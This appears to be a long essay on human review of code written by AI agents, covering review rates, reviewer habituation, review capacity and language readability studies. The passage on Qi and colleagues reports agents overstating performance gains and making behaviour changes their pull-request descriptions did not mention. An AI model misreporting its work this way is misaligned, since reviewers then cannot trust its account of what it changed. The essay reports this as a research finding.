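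O'Reilly's *The Real Problem with Software Development*, written when AI tools were much weaker, argued that people would have to understand generated code until AI could produce it as reliably as compilers do. Agents are now much closer to that standard, but better coding doesn't make a vague request precise. Ball expects most bugs to come from people asking for the wrong thing, and critics of the comparison with compilers make a similar point. One of them, Jason Gorman, founder of the software training company Codemanship, writes that the hard part of programming has always been "knowing exactly what to ask for" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

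Mistakes are also easier to fix in a compiler than in an agent built on a large language model. Fowler notes that when people find a bug in an ordinary program, they can usually fix it or at least switch off the faulty part. A compiler's maintainers can do this, and everyone who uses the new version benefits. But if an agent tends to treat missing prices as zero, its developers can't open up the model and correct the line responsible.

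The comparison also leaves open what people, or agents, would keep and edit. Compilers let programmers stop reading assembly because the programmers kept the source code. To show why that matters, Sam Ruby, who writes the blog intertwingly, compiled a group chat program called Campfire from Rails into C and compared the two versions:

| | Campfire in Rails | Campfire in C |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 60,000 tokens | About 4 million tokens |
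| Lines that mention `boosts` | 20 | 1,220 |
| Lines that mention `involvement` | 28 | 593 |

Sam Ruby acknowledges that the sizes aren't quite comparable, because the C version also includes the compiled Rails framework. But the framework never mentions `boosts`, so all 1,220 of those lines come from Campfire. An agent changing how boosts work could load the whole Rails version at once and look at 20 lines, but the C version is far too big to load. An agent writing C directly would surely write less than a compiler does, so the experiment exaggerates the gap, but it still gives even a team of agents a reason to keep a shorter, higher-level version.

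That version could be a collection of prompts, as Cass suggests. The prompts would have to settle every question the owner's request left open, and a text precise enough to do that would start to look like a program. People would have to read that text or trust someone who had.

The comparison with compilers works much better where a precise standard already exists. The email service HEY has a new mail server written in Rust, and Sam Ruby, though sceptical of the general argument, sees the logic of that choice. The older version can serve as a reference. If the two versions handle the same messages differently, the team knows to investigate, even if nobody on it reads Rust.

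### Hard languages and token-saving languages

Teams often chose readable languages over faster or stricter ones because their members could learn them, but Ronacher observes in *Fast and Hard Code* that agents have largely removed this reason. He sees people shipping Rust who might not have chosen it before. The internet company Cloudflare built part of a new service in Zig, a less common language, and it takes up only about 100 kilobytes. The web company Vercel released a small, fast coding agent, also in Zig. As far as Ronacher can tell, AI wrote much of the code in these projects. He has also seen people take on network drivers, very old hardware and their own cryptography, which many developers couldn't have attempted before. He concludes that the world may get more bad software, but also more developers who want their software to be small and fast.

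These gains are real, and a rule that people may ship only code in languages they can read would give up many of them. But a program's speed is easier to check than its correctness. The programmer Dan Luu argues that AI has made it possible to speed up software with little effort, but Norman's *Hardly Promethean* also relays his cautions. Agents tend to overfit benchmarks, tuning a program to the speed test rather than to the work it will do in practice. They are also poor at designing experiments without human help, and a rigorous result still takes as long as it used to.

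Cryptographic code can pass its tests and still be insecure. For example, a program that chooses its secret keys in a predictable way will still encrypt and decrypt every test message correctly. Experts used to discourage amateurs from writing such code partly because it can look fine and be worthless. It is still hard to know whether the code is secure, even when an agent makes it easy to write.

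Some designers go further than picking a hard language and create new ones that people aren't meant to write, usually to save tokens. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and Alderson points out in *Which programming languages are most token efficient* that code takes up much of that limit for a coding agent. Shorter code would allow longer sessions and need less computing power.

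One such language is ilo (2026), whose documentation introduces it as "A programming language AI agents write, not humans". Its creator, Daniel John Morris, prefers symbols to English words and a small vocabulary with one way to do each thing, according to Morris (2026), in *ilo 0.12.0*. The language is still experimental. The documentation compares a Python function that adds tax to the price of an order with its ilo equivalent. In Python:

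```python
def total(price, quantity, rate):
    sub = price * quantity
    tax = sub * rate
    return sub + tax
```

The ilo version fits on one line, which begins with the function's name and inputs:

```text
tot p:n q:n r:n>n;
```

The name is `tot`, and the inputs are `p`, `q` and `r`. Each `n` stands for a number, and `>n` means that the result is a number too. The rest of the line does the calculation:

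```text
s=*p q;t=*s r;+s t
```

Semicolons separate the steps. Operators come before the values they apply to, so `*p q` multiplies the price by the quantity, and `+s t` adds the tax to the subtotal.

Morris counts 10 tokens and 20 characters, against 30 tokens and 90 characters for the Python. The whole line actually has 36 characters, and 10 tokens is probably too low as well, because models usually split strings of symbols like these into many small pieces. More importantly, most of the saving has little to do with the language. Python also allows short names and crowded lines:

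```python
def tot(p,q,r):s=p*q;t=s*r;return s+t
```

This has 37 characters, one more than the ilo version. The ilo line also declares that its values are numbers, but nearly everything removed from the original was spaces and names like `price` and `quantity`, which the programmer put there for a reader.

Gorman objects to such languages in *The AI Ready Software Developer 23*, part of a series on programming with AI. He also argues for readable code, even when AI writes it, in SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026). He asks how much of a program is syntax, such as reserved words and semicolons, and how much is names that people chose, which a new syntax can't shorten without losing their meaning. He argues that names matter to agents too, because the people who instruct them use ordinary words. He doesn't expect a good result if someone asks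 for a change to the sales tax and the function is called `v_tx`. ilo's example calls the tax `t`, which could as easily stand for the total or the time. Gorman adds that models, like people, make more mistakes when code is unclear.

He also argues that models would need an enormous number of examples to learn a new general-purpose language, and that nobody is going to write millions of them in a language people can't read. This point is weaker, because Willison (2025) had already argued that most new languages resemble existing ones, so a description of a few thousand tokens is often enough for a model, and an agent can correct its mistakes by running the compiler repeatedly. That answers the objection about training, but the description offsets some of the tokens the language saves. If the description takes 3,000 tokens and each function saves 20, as Morris's own count implies, the agent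 has to handle 150 such functions in a session before the language saves anything.

Gorman's last argument is that models get stuck on unfamiliar problems, so people will always have to edit the code. Huntley's two years without writing code make that harder to accept as a general rule. The argument about names would still apply even if no person ever edited the code again.

So far these languages have attracted few users. Andrea Griffiths, who works with developers at GitHub, told The New Stack, in the article that Slashdot summarised, that she had seen attempts at "AI-first" languages but none with meaningful adoption. A language designed for agents can also be readable to people. NanoLang requires programmers to include tests and avoids ambiguous syntax, and its creator, Jordan Hubbard, designed it for both human readers and AI (Willison, 2026, *jordanhubbard/nanolang*). The Rails homepage,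 quoted in intertwingly's *What Happens After You IPO?* (2026), advertises code that saves tokens and is also "beautiful for humans to review". Although Rails can hide a good deal from a reviewer, it saves tokens mainly through shared conventions, such as storing every `Story` in a table called `stories`, which a person who knows them can use as well as an agent can.

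## How closely people review code written by agents

In mid-2025, GitHub projects merged more than half of their agent-written pull requests without any human review, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%. The share for pull requests written by people stayed at about 14% throughout.

These figures come from the histories of 2,860 public projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. In the typical project, people gave some review to almost every merged change in every month, whether an agent or a person wrote it. The high early figure came from a minority of projects that hardly reviewed agents' work. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to 13%.

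Projects that skip some reviews seem to decide which to skip by risk. They merged without review 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for people's changes varied less, from 8% to 14%. This is an understandable way to save time, but people who would rather test code than read it depend on the tests being right.

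### Who counts as a reviewer

"Any human review" is a low bar. Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if the only person in its discussion is the one who opened it or told the agent to write it. They also report who took part, averaged across projects over the whole period:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
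| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The first row is well above 12% partly because it includes the early months. It also weights every project equally, whether the project has three pull requests or three thousand.

In the second row, agents' pull requests get either more independent review than people's or less, depending on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an agent to fix the page that crashes when a product has no price, then comments on the result and merges it. If the agent is the author, she is an independent reviewer, and by that definition 65.5% of agents' pull requests had one, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is a tool, like a text editor, she has reviewed her own work,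 and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%.

Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. For the question of whether code must be readable, the developer should count as a reader, because she didn't write the code and has to work out what it does. She is less likely to catch mistakes in her own request. If she forgot when instructing the agent that some products have a price that only takes effect next week, she probably won't think of it when she reviews the code either, though a colleague might. When she reviews alone, nobody else learns the code, and spreading that knowledge is one of the purposes of review.

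Since mid-2025, more agent-written changes have received some human review, but the share of reviews that involve a second person has grown only modestly.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found human oversight getting weaker, not stronger. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025, and compared each person's earlier reviews with the later ones. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. The change was larger between the first and last tenth of people's reviews:

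| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers stop looking closely after seeing many acceptable changes. They checked some alternatives and found that the pull requests weren't getting smaller and that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Approvals of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. A reviewer's experience with agents predicted approval better than the date did, but the two increase together for each reviewer, so they are hard to separate.

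Code quality is missing from this analysis. Agents improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but keep inspecting just as closely, so the drop in comments points to habituation. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. Reviewers also usually have fewer complaints about changes they approve than about changes they send back, so the rise in approvals would explain some of the drop in comments, whatever caused that rise.

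A follow-up study of the same 400 reviewers makes the decline look milder. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) measured the vocabulary of over 10,000 comments, how often they referred to particular pieces of code, and whether they asked for something to be done. None of these declined as reviewers gained experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17.5 words. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as detailed as before. This could mean that they reviewed carefully and the code improved, or that they skimmed most changes and read a few properly.

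These results are compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that more agent-written code gets reviewed. Yu and colleagues studied only reviewed pull requests, and their data end in July 2025, when projects still merged many agent-written changes without review. Since then, projects may have started to review more of these changes while individual reviewers approve them more readily. Researchers could test whether reviewers become less careful by planting defects in agents' pull requests over several months and checking whether experienced reviewers find fewer of them as the months pass.

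### Comments and approvals as evidence of reading

AI reviewers now do much of the visible reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests written by agents with 5,574 written by people in the same projects. Of the reviewed pull requests written by agents, 57.63% had comments only from AI, 8.08% only from people and 34.29% from both. Of the reviewed pull requests written by people, 52.93% had comments only from AI and 25.21% only from people.

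Of all pull requests, including those with no review, people helped review 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The 8.08% therefore doesn't show that people have nearly stopped looking at agents' code. The main difference is that people reviewing agents' code usually had an AI reviewer alongside them.

About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only seeing a red warning sign. Duma and colleagues counted most other human comments as review, including "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks".

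Approval is a stricter measure than commenting. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every pull request that agents and people opened in five projects in the first half of 2025. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the 1,059 from agents, nearly all of them from an agent called Devin, and 53% of the 953 from people. For pull requests meant to make software faster, the paper's main subject, the figures were 24% and 41% across a wider set of projects.

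These five projects approved a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's, but they also merged a smaller share without approval. They merged 12% of the agents' unapproved pull requests and 61% of people's, and most of the people merged their own. This works out at roughly 8% of all agents' pull requests merged without anyone else's approval, compared with 29% of people's. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, so a person has to decide to merge them, while a trusted developer can often merge her own. When an agent works through a developer's account, she can merge its code as easily as her own.

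Counting comments by account can make AI reviews look like human ones. In crewAI, one of the five projects, 220 of the 283 agent-written pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that "a crew of AI Agents" had made the review. On 162 of those, it was the only comment from anyone but the author.

crewAI also provides something close to an experiment. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its description, duplicated some results. The automated review appeared within two minutes, no approval followed, and Devin closed the request eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The readability of the code can't explain the difference, because both requests deleted the same lines.

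The studies' headline figures look less contradictory when they all describe the same thing, the share of pull requests that lacked a human check:

| Study | What was missing | Agents' | People's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Any human review, among merged requests in February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% |
| Duma and colleagues | Any visible human participation | 69.9% | 69.2% |
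| Qi and colleagues | Approval by someone other than the author, in five projects | 65% | 47% |

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Agarwal and colleagues included only merged changes, while the other two studies also included pull requests that projects rejected or ignored. The data from Qi and colleagues predate most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found. The results also depend heavily on the choice of projects. Across all the popular projects that Duma and colleagues examined, 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review by a person or an AI. In the projects where they could also study people's pull requests, the figure was 29%.

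A reviewer may read a pull request carefully, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count such silent approvals as unreviewed because they can't tell them apart from changes nobody looked at. The developer who invoked the agent may also have read the code in her editor and asked for corrections before she opened the pull request, and GitHub has no record of that review. These studies cover only public projects, so they can't show how closely people review code inside companies.

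### What people find when they read

The best way to measure what reviewers notice is to plant defects. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) did this in *First Come First Served*, using human-written code, before coding agents were common. They asked 106 people, most of them professional developers, to review a Java change in five files, fewer than 300 lines in total. The participants didn't know that the first and last files each contained a bug.

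One bug was a corner case. Slightly shortened, it looked like this:

```java
// Customers at level 2 to 4 receive a 10% discount.
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
    discountRate = 0.1;
}
```

The code gives no discount to customers at level 2, because `> 2` should be `>= 2`. The other bug was in a list of shipping costs by country:

```java
case "UK":
    shippingCost = shippingCost * 1.27;
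default:
    shippingCost = shippingCost * 2;
```

In this older style of Java, the program continues into the next case unless the programmer writes `break`. The code therefore adds the 27% surcharge to British customers' prices and then doubles the result.

Fregnan and colleagues gave about half the participants the discount file first and the shipping file last, and reversed the order for the others.

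| Planted bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the discount file from first to last cut the odds of finding its bug by 64%. The difference for the missing `break` was too small to rule out chance. Thirty participants found neither bug and 26 found both. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet when Fregnan and colleagues asked afterwards, about three quarters said the position of the files hadn't affected whether they found the bugs.

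File order also seems to matter outside the laboratory. In pull requests from 138 Java projects, later files attracted fewer comments, even after allowing for their size and whether they contained tests. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how closely people read it. This is relevant to agents' code because most pull requests by agents change more than one file.

The discount code was very easy to read. It was short, with sensible names and a comment stating the rule that the code broke, yet half of the participants missed the bug. They might have missed more in less readable code, which the experiment didn't test, but readability clearly wasn't enough for them all to catch it. Go or Rust would have helped with the other bug, a missing `break`. In those languages, a program doesn't run on into the next case by accident, so reviewers don't have to check for this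 mistake.

The participants were reviewing an unfamiliar program with nothing at stake, so coworkers who know the code might do better. But Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task.

Mistakes also get through in real projects. Qi and colleagues tested 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered a clear improvement, three improved less than the agent had claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was supposed to handle. One agent had replaced a simple search with a faster method that missed entries if the program had added them in descending order, which the project later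 fixed. Projects may have merged some of the 30 without anyone reading them, so the results show what gets past a project's checks as a whole rather than what a careful reader would miss.

There is also some evidence of careful reading. Reviewers sometimes have to look beyond the diff, as with the shop's bug fix. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) looked for signs of this in 92,042 comments that people had left on agents' pull requests. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named existing code that the change didn't touch. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to another function that already existed elsewhere in the project. The true share is probably higher, because the detection method misses many such references. Farrag found no robust difference between reviews of agents' code and reviews of people's code.

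### More code than people can read

Each engineer at Anthropic now merges eight times as much code as before, and even a diligent reviewer would struggle to keep up. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and ignores their quality, but a reviewer still has to read the lines, good or bad. Claude is now the "primary creator and reviewer" of Anthropic's code, according to the company's deputy security chief (Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*).

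Other companies report similar growth. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, describes a lab that was merging more than 30,000 changes a day by September. The software company Honeycomb went from about 30 merges on its busiest weekdays to about 74, according to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. AI wrote at least 82.6% of Honeycomb's new code by June 2026, up from almost none. Incidents increased roughly in line with the number of changes, so each change was about as risky as before.

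Thomas Depierre, a programmer who doubts that AI coding tools are useful, argues that people can't properly review as much code as these tools produce. *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* (Depierre, 2026) cites two limits from research on code review. Reviewers find few further problems after about an hour, however much code is left, and they become ineffective above about 400 lines an hour. Depierre guesses that most people can manage about two one-hour sessions a day, so they could review about 800 lines, including tests, settings and routine code.

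Suppose each engineer on a team used to merge 100 lines a day and review the same amount of a colleague's code. At 400 lines an hour, the review took 15 minutes a day. With eight times as much code, it would take two hours, the most that Depierre thinks most people can manage. If they had started at 200 lines a day, they would now need four hours.

A more readable language would help only a little. If it cut reviewing time by a fifth, a reviewer could get through 500 lines an hour instead of 400, or 1,000 a day instead of 800, which is a small gain next to an eightfold increase. A team facing that increase would still have to merge less code, read some of it less closely or leave part of the checking to machines.

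Depierre's limits are rough, since renaming a function in 1,000 places takes little effort to review, while 20 lines that handle passwords may need an hour. The limits come from people reviewing other people's code, and he admits that nobody has shown that reviewers do equally well with code from AI. He mentions tentative evidence that they find fewer defects in AI code while feeling more confident. His conclusion also depends on the assumption that a person has to read every line. If machines can reliably check the routine parts, reviewers could use the same two hours for the riskiest code.

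Many programmers say they respond to the extra code by skimming. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help analyse 3,100 articles and Reddit discussions about code review. One of the writers describes an engineer who reviews 200 AI-written pull requests in a sprint as "skimming, not reading". A sprint is a planning period that often lasts two weeks. An engineer who did nothing but review code for ten eight-hour days would have 24 minutes for each of the 200 pull requests.

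Some of these programmers also think reviewers read tidy code less carefully. Agents' code tends to look professional, and one writer warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others say the polish makes them more suspicious. These are opinions, and an AI may have written some of them. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from them, which they present as something to test. If tidy code does make reviewers less careful, a readable language could save them time but let more bugs through, because they would feel they understood a change before they had checked it.

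## Whether the programming language changes how well people review

The best evidence on this question comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Its developers write new low-level code in both C++ and Rust, and in 2025 they added slightly more Rust than C++. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, compared what happened to changes in the two languages:

| Measure | Rust changes compared with C++ changes |
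|---|---|
| Revisions per change | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Rollback rate, medium and large changes | About a quarter of the C++ rate |

In a rollback, developers withdraw a change that they have already merged, usually because it broke something.

To make the comparison fairer, Vander Stoep included only changes by Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++, and compared changes of similar size. A line of Rust does slightly more than a line of C++ on average, so Rust reviewers had slightly more to check in a change of the same length. Rust changes have also needed fewer revisions than C++ changes every year since 2023, so the difference doesn't come from one unusual year.

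### What the Android figures can show

Nobody assigned the languages at random. Rust came to Android much later than C++, so Rust changes are probably more often made to newer code, which has fewer old parts that a change could break. Teams also decide which projects suit Rust, and they may pick projects where it will do well.

Rust's advantage in review time grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had become better at Rust. If so, a team new to Rust wouldn't get the full 25% saving at first. C++ changes took noticeably longer to review only when they were large. Small and medium changes took about as long in both languages, or slightly less in Rust.

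A shorter review isn't necessarily a better one, because a reviewer can save time by approving changes unread. Vander Stoep also doesn't say whether his figure counts only the time people spent reading or the whole time until approval, including waiting. Rust's lower rollback rate is somewhat reassuring, because careless reviews should let more faults through. But the compiler alone could explain the lower rate.

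Suppose developers make 80 mistakes that a C++ compiler lets through, each bad enough to cause a rollback. Rust's compiler would reject 60 of them, and reviewers catch half of whatever reaches them in either language:

| | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the developers make | 80 | 80 |
| Mistakes the compiler rejects | 0 | 60 |
| Mistakes that reach review | 80 | 20 |
| Mistakes the reviewers catch | 40 | 10 |
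| Rollbacks | 40 | 10 |

Rollbacks fall to a quarter, as in Android, even though the reviewers are equally good in both columns. Reviews would also be shorter and lead to fewer revisions, because there would be fewer mistakes to discuss. So all three Android figures could occur even if people read Rust no better than C++.

Memory errors show the compiler's contribution more directly. Judging from Google's past data, C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, Android's developers have found one, which they fixed before release. People have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. About 4% of Android's Rust is in `unsafe` blocks, so a reviewer looking for memory errors can concentrate on those blocks. Vander Stoep thinks the extra scrutiny they get is one reason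 they have caused so little trouble.

The Android data support Seemann and Szoke's case for strict compilers more than Google's own case for Go, which is about easy reading. Rust is strict, but Francia finds it less readable than Go. Google's engineers did report in a 2022 survey that Rust was easier to review and more likely to be correct. However, C++ is notoriously complicated, so Rust could be easier to review than C++ and still harder than Go or Python. Vander Stoep left out Java and Kotlin, which do different jobs in Android. He also didn't separate AI-generated code from the rest, so it isn't clear whether Rust's advantage is the same when an agent writes the code.

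### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment designed to compare how many planted bugs reviewers find in two languages.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier experiments on code review. Six used only Java, one only C, one only Python and one only JavaScript. Most tested a tool, such as one that splits a large change into parts. Others varied the comments reviewers could already see or, in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, the order of the files.

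Tufano and colleagues' experiment comes closest to comparing languages, although it was about reviews written by AI. Twenty-nine people, nearly all working developers, carried out 72 reviews of six small programs. Each program had a Java version and a Python version, and the researchers had planted 48 problems across the 12 versions. Their analysis accounted for the language and other factors, such as the reviewer's experience.

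The odds of finding a planted problem were about 45% lower in Python than in Java, but with so few reviews, the data are compatible with anything from 75% lower odds to about 20% higher. The language had no significant effect on reviewing time either, even though the Python programs were much shorter (1,159 lines in total, against 1,849 for Java).

These numbers are a by-product of the experiment and a poor test of the languages. Participants reviewed code only in languages they knew, and nine of the 29 knew just one of the two. The planted problems also differed between the languages. The noughts-and-crosses program had two in Java and seven in Python, while the stopwatch program had seven in Java and four in Python. The analysis adjusted for the program and the type of problem, but it couldn't account for problems being easier to spot in one version than in the other. In a third of the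 reviews, participants started with a list of all the planted problems, so those reviews are almost no evidence of what people notice unaided.

Fregnan and colleagues explain why they used only Java. Programmers in different languages follow different conventions, so a researcher must either translate the code literally, which makes it unnatural, or rewrite it, which makes it a different puzzle. Their bug with the missing discount shows the problem. In Java, the faulty condition was `membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5`, and a Python programmer would probably write it like this:

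```python
if 2 < membership_level < 5:
    discount_rate = 0.1
```

The mistake is the same, but the condition is now written like a range in a mathematics textbook, which could make the mistake easier to notice or easier to miss. If Python reviewers found it more often, researchers would want to know whether the cause was Python as a whole or just this notation.

Their other bug, the missing `break`, has no direct equivalent in Python, Go or Rust. One participant who found it reported always checking for `break` after forgetting it in the past. An experiment comparing two languages would not measure the benefit of skipping that check if it planted only bugs that can occur in both.

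Such an experiment would also need many reviewers. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the planted bugs in one language and 60% in the other, and each person looks for one bug. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need nearly 400 reviewers for each language. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 in total. Giving each reviewer several bugs would reduce the number needed, but professionals are hard to recruit. Tufano and colleagues invited 82 developers, but only 40 agreed to take part and 32 completed at least one review.

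Experiments on programming languages are rare in general. The researcher Antti-Juhani Kaijanaho searched for studies of how language design affects people's performance and found only 22 randomised trials between the 1950s and 2012, according to AccessComputing, a project at the University of Washington.

### Finding bugs in C++ and Python

Some experiments have measured how people read code in different languages, though not during code review. In *An eye-tracking study assessing the comprehension of c++ and Python source code* (2014), Turner and colleagues gave 38 students short pieces of C++ or Python code and tracked their eyes as they either described what the code did or looked for a bug. The language made no significant difference to the students' accuracy or speed, but it did affect how often they looked at the lines with bugs.

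The result is weak evidence that the two languages are equally easy to check. A study of 38 students can miss a moderate difference. The snippets also had only 10 to 12 lines, and a language's advantages may appear only in programs large enough that people lose track of them.

In *Assessing the Effect of Programming Language and Task Type on Eye Movements*, Mansoor, Peterson and colleagues (2024) criticise the earlier study for showing code as images, which students couldn't scroll, edit or run. They gave 14 students from a Python course longer programs in an ordinary code editor. Each student fixed bugs and added features in both languages, so the experiment measured reading and writing together.

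The type of task affected the students' eye movements more than the language did. Students took longer looks at the code when fixing a bug than when adding a feature, in both languages. After adjusting for code length, Mansoor and colleagues found that students spent about as much time looking at C++ as at Python.

That adjustment makes sense for a study of eye movements, but it removes one way a language could help. Suppose a program takes 1,200 characters in C++ and 800 in Python. If people spend the same time on each character, they will read the Python version in two thirds of the time. That would help a reviewer, as long as the shorter code didn't hide anything she needed to know. The experiment can't show how large this benefit is, because it had 14 students and used a different problem for each version.

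The style of the code may matter as well as the language. Flint, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Eye Tracking Study on How Developers Classify and Debug Python*, asked 29 people, mostly students, to find bugs by reading Python programs written in different styles. One program was supposed to cube a number but also multiplied the result by three. Style didn't significantly affect participants' ability to find the bugs, but they looked at functional code more often and for longer, and were less confident in their answers about it.

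This counts slightly against the argument that functional programming helps reviewers because each result depends only on the function's inputs. But cubing a number involves nothing outside the function, so the program could not test that advantage. Many students also learn other styles first, and people who write functional code every day might have found it just as comfortable as the other styles.

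### Whether people read the types

Ronacher suggested that reviewers might benefit if authors wrote out types that the compiler can work out by itself. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static typing, allows both forms, so it suits an experiment on this. Both of these lines record whether a number is divisible by three:

```typescript
let divBy3: boolean = !(i % 3)
let divBy3 = !(i % 3)
```

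In the first line, `boolean` means that the value is either true or false. In *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026) showed people programs with either all such types written out or none. They recruited 26 participants, mostly undergraduates, and had usable data from 22. The participants summarised four programs and looked for bugs in four others, so this study also tested reading. Two of the bugs were type errors, such as a value of the wrong kind, and two were logic errors.

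People didn't look at declarations more often when the declarations included types. If readers use types as documentation, we would expect them to look back at those declarations more often. Either these readers had little use for the types, or one look was enough.

The experiment doesn't rule out that types help reviewers. Ten of the 22 participants described themselves as inexperienced or very inexperienced with TypeScript, and people may have to learn to look for types before they benefit from them. The participants could also see the whole program, whereas Ronacher complained about reviewing with only a diff, which often doesn't show where a value comes from.

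There is better evidence that types help people write and repair code. AccessComputing summarises experiments in which programmers who had to use an unfamiliar library worked faster with static typing. In another experiment, people fixed type errors faster in Java than in Groovy, which served as a version of Java without static typing. These programmers had a compiler to point out mistakes, so the experiments measured the benefit of the compiler's checks as well as the benefit of the written types.

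Type checkers can remove some bugs before review. Flint, Dyer and Sharif describe a study by Gao and colleagues, who took 400 known bugs in JavaScript programs and added types by hand. TypeScript or a similar tool, Flow, would have caught 60 of them, or 15%, leaving the rest for people or tests to find. The figure probably understates what a checker catches from day to day, because programmers had already removed many simpler mistakes before the code became public. Even so, Rust checks for more than TypeScript does, and a team that moves from JavaScript to TypeScript shouldn't expect rollbacks to fall nearly as much as they did when Android adopted Rust.

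### Small constructs that mislead readers

The experiments with the clearest results compare small constructs rather than whole languages. These constructs, called atoms of confusion, are tiny pieces of valid code that people tend to misread and that a programmer could replace with something clearer. Gopstein and colleagues first tested them in C, and Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students. Each student saw seven short programs, some with a confusing construct and some without, and had to work out from reading alone what they would print.

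For seven of the 14 constructs, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake with the confusing version. Three of the 14 are below, with simpler names than in the experiment. The last column lists languages that don't allow the construct.

| Confusing version | Clearer version | Not possible in |
|---|---|---|
| `a = b++;` | `a = b; b += 1;` | Go, Python, Rust |
| `if (a) f(); g();` | `if (a) { f(); } g();` | Go, Rust |
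| `b = a == 3 ? 2 : 1;` | `if (a == 3) { b = 2; } else { b = 1; }` | Go |

In the second row, `g()` runs whether or not the condition is true, but the layout makes it look conditional. Go and Rust require braces, so a reviewer never has to work out which statements depend on the condition.

The short form in the third row is relevant to Google's argument that Go is easier to review because it has fewer ways to express an idea. Go doesn't have this form, and many programmers miss it. When someone on the programming forum Stack Overflow asked how to turn true or false into a number in Java, the most popular answer used it, and commenters considered it the most readable. But Gopstein and colleagues found that it made people significantly more likely to misread C. Programmers can therefore be wrong about what is readable, and Go's designers may have had good reason to leave the short form out.

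Java rules out some of the constructs that confuse people in C. Langhout and Aniche couldn't translate seven of the original C constructs into Java, in several cases because Java's type system rejects them. C, for example, lets a programmer use a number as a true-or-false condition, and Java doesn't. The confusing constructs are common in C and C++, appearing on average once every 23 lines in the 14 popular projects that Gopstein and colleagues studied. According to *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025), researchers have also linked such constructs to bug-prone code in Java projects.

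This evidence makes it plausible that a language with fewer confusing constructs would help reviewers, but the size of the benefit is unknown. The students were beginners who had to predict an exact output. Experienced reviewers would misread fewer of these constructs, but they also have less time for each line. A team can also get much of the benefit without changing its language, because automatic style checkers can reject most of the constructs in the table before anyone reviews the code.

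### What looks readable to whom

Stefik and Siebert (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, compared whole languages, but they measured writing. They recruited people who had never programmed and gave them example programs without explaining the individual lines. The participants then had six minutes for each of six small programs of their own. One group used Randomo, a language in which the researchers had replaced most keywords with random symbols. It served as a placebo, like the sugar pill in a medical trial. The scores show the average share of each program that people got right:

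| Language | Average score | Significantly better than Randomo |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 56% | Yes |
| Python | 53% | Yes |
| Quorum | 51% | Yes |
| Perl | 43% | No |
| Java | 40% | No |
| Randomo | 34% | – |

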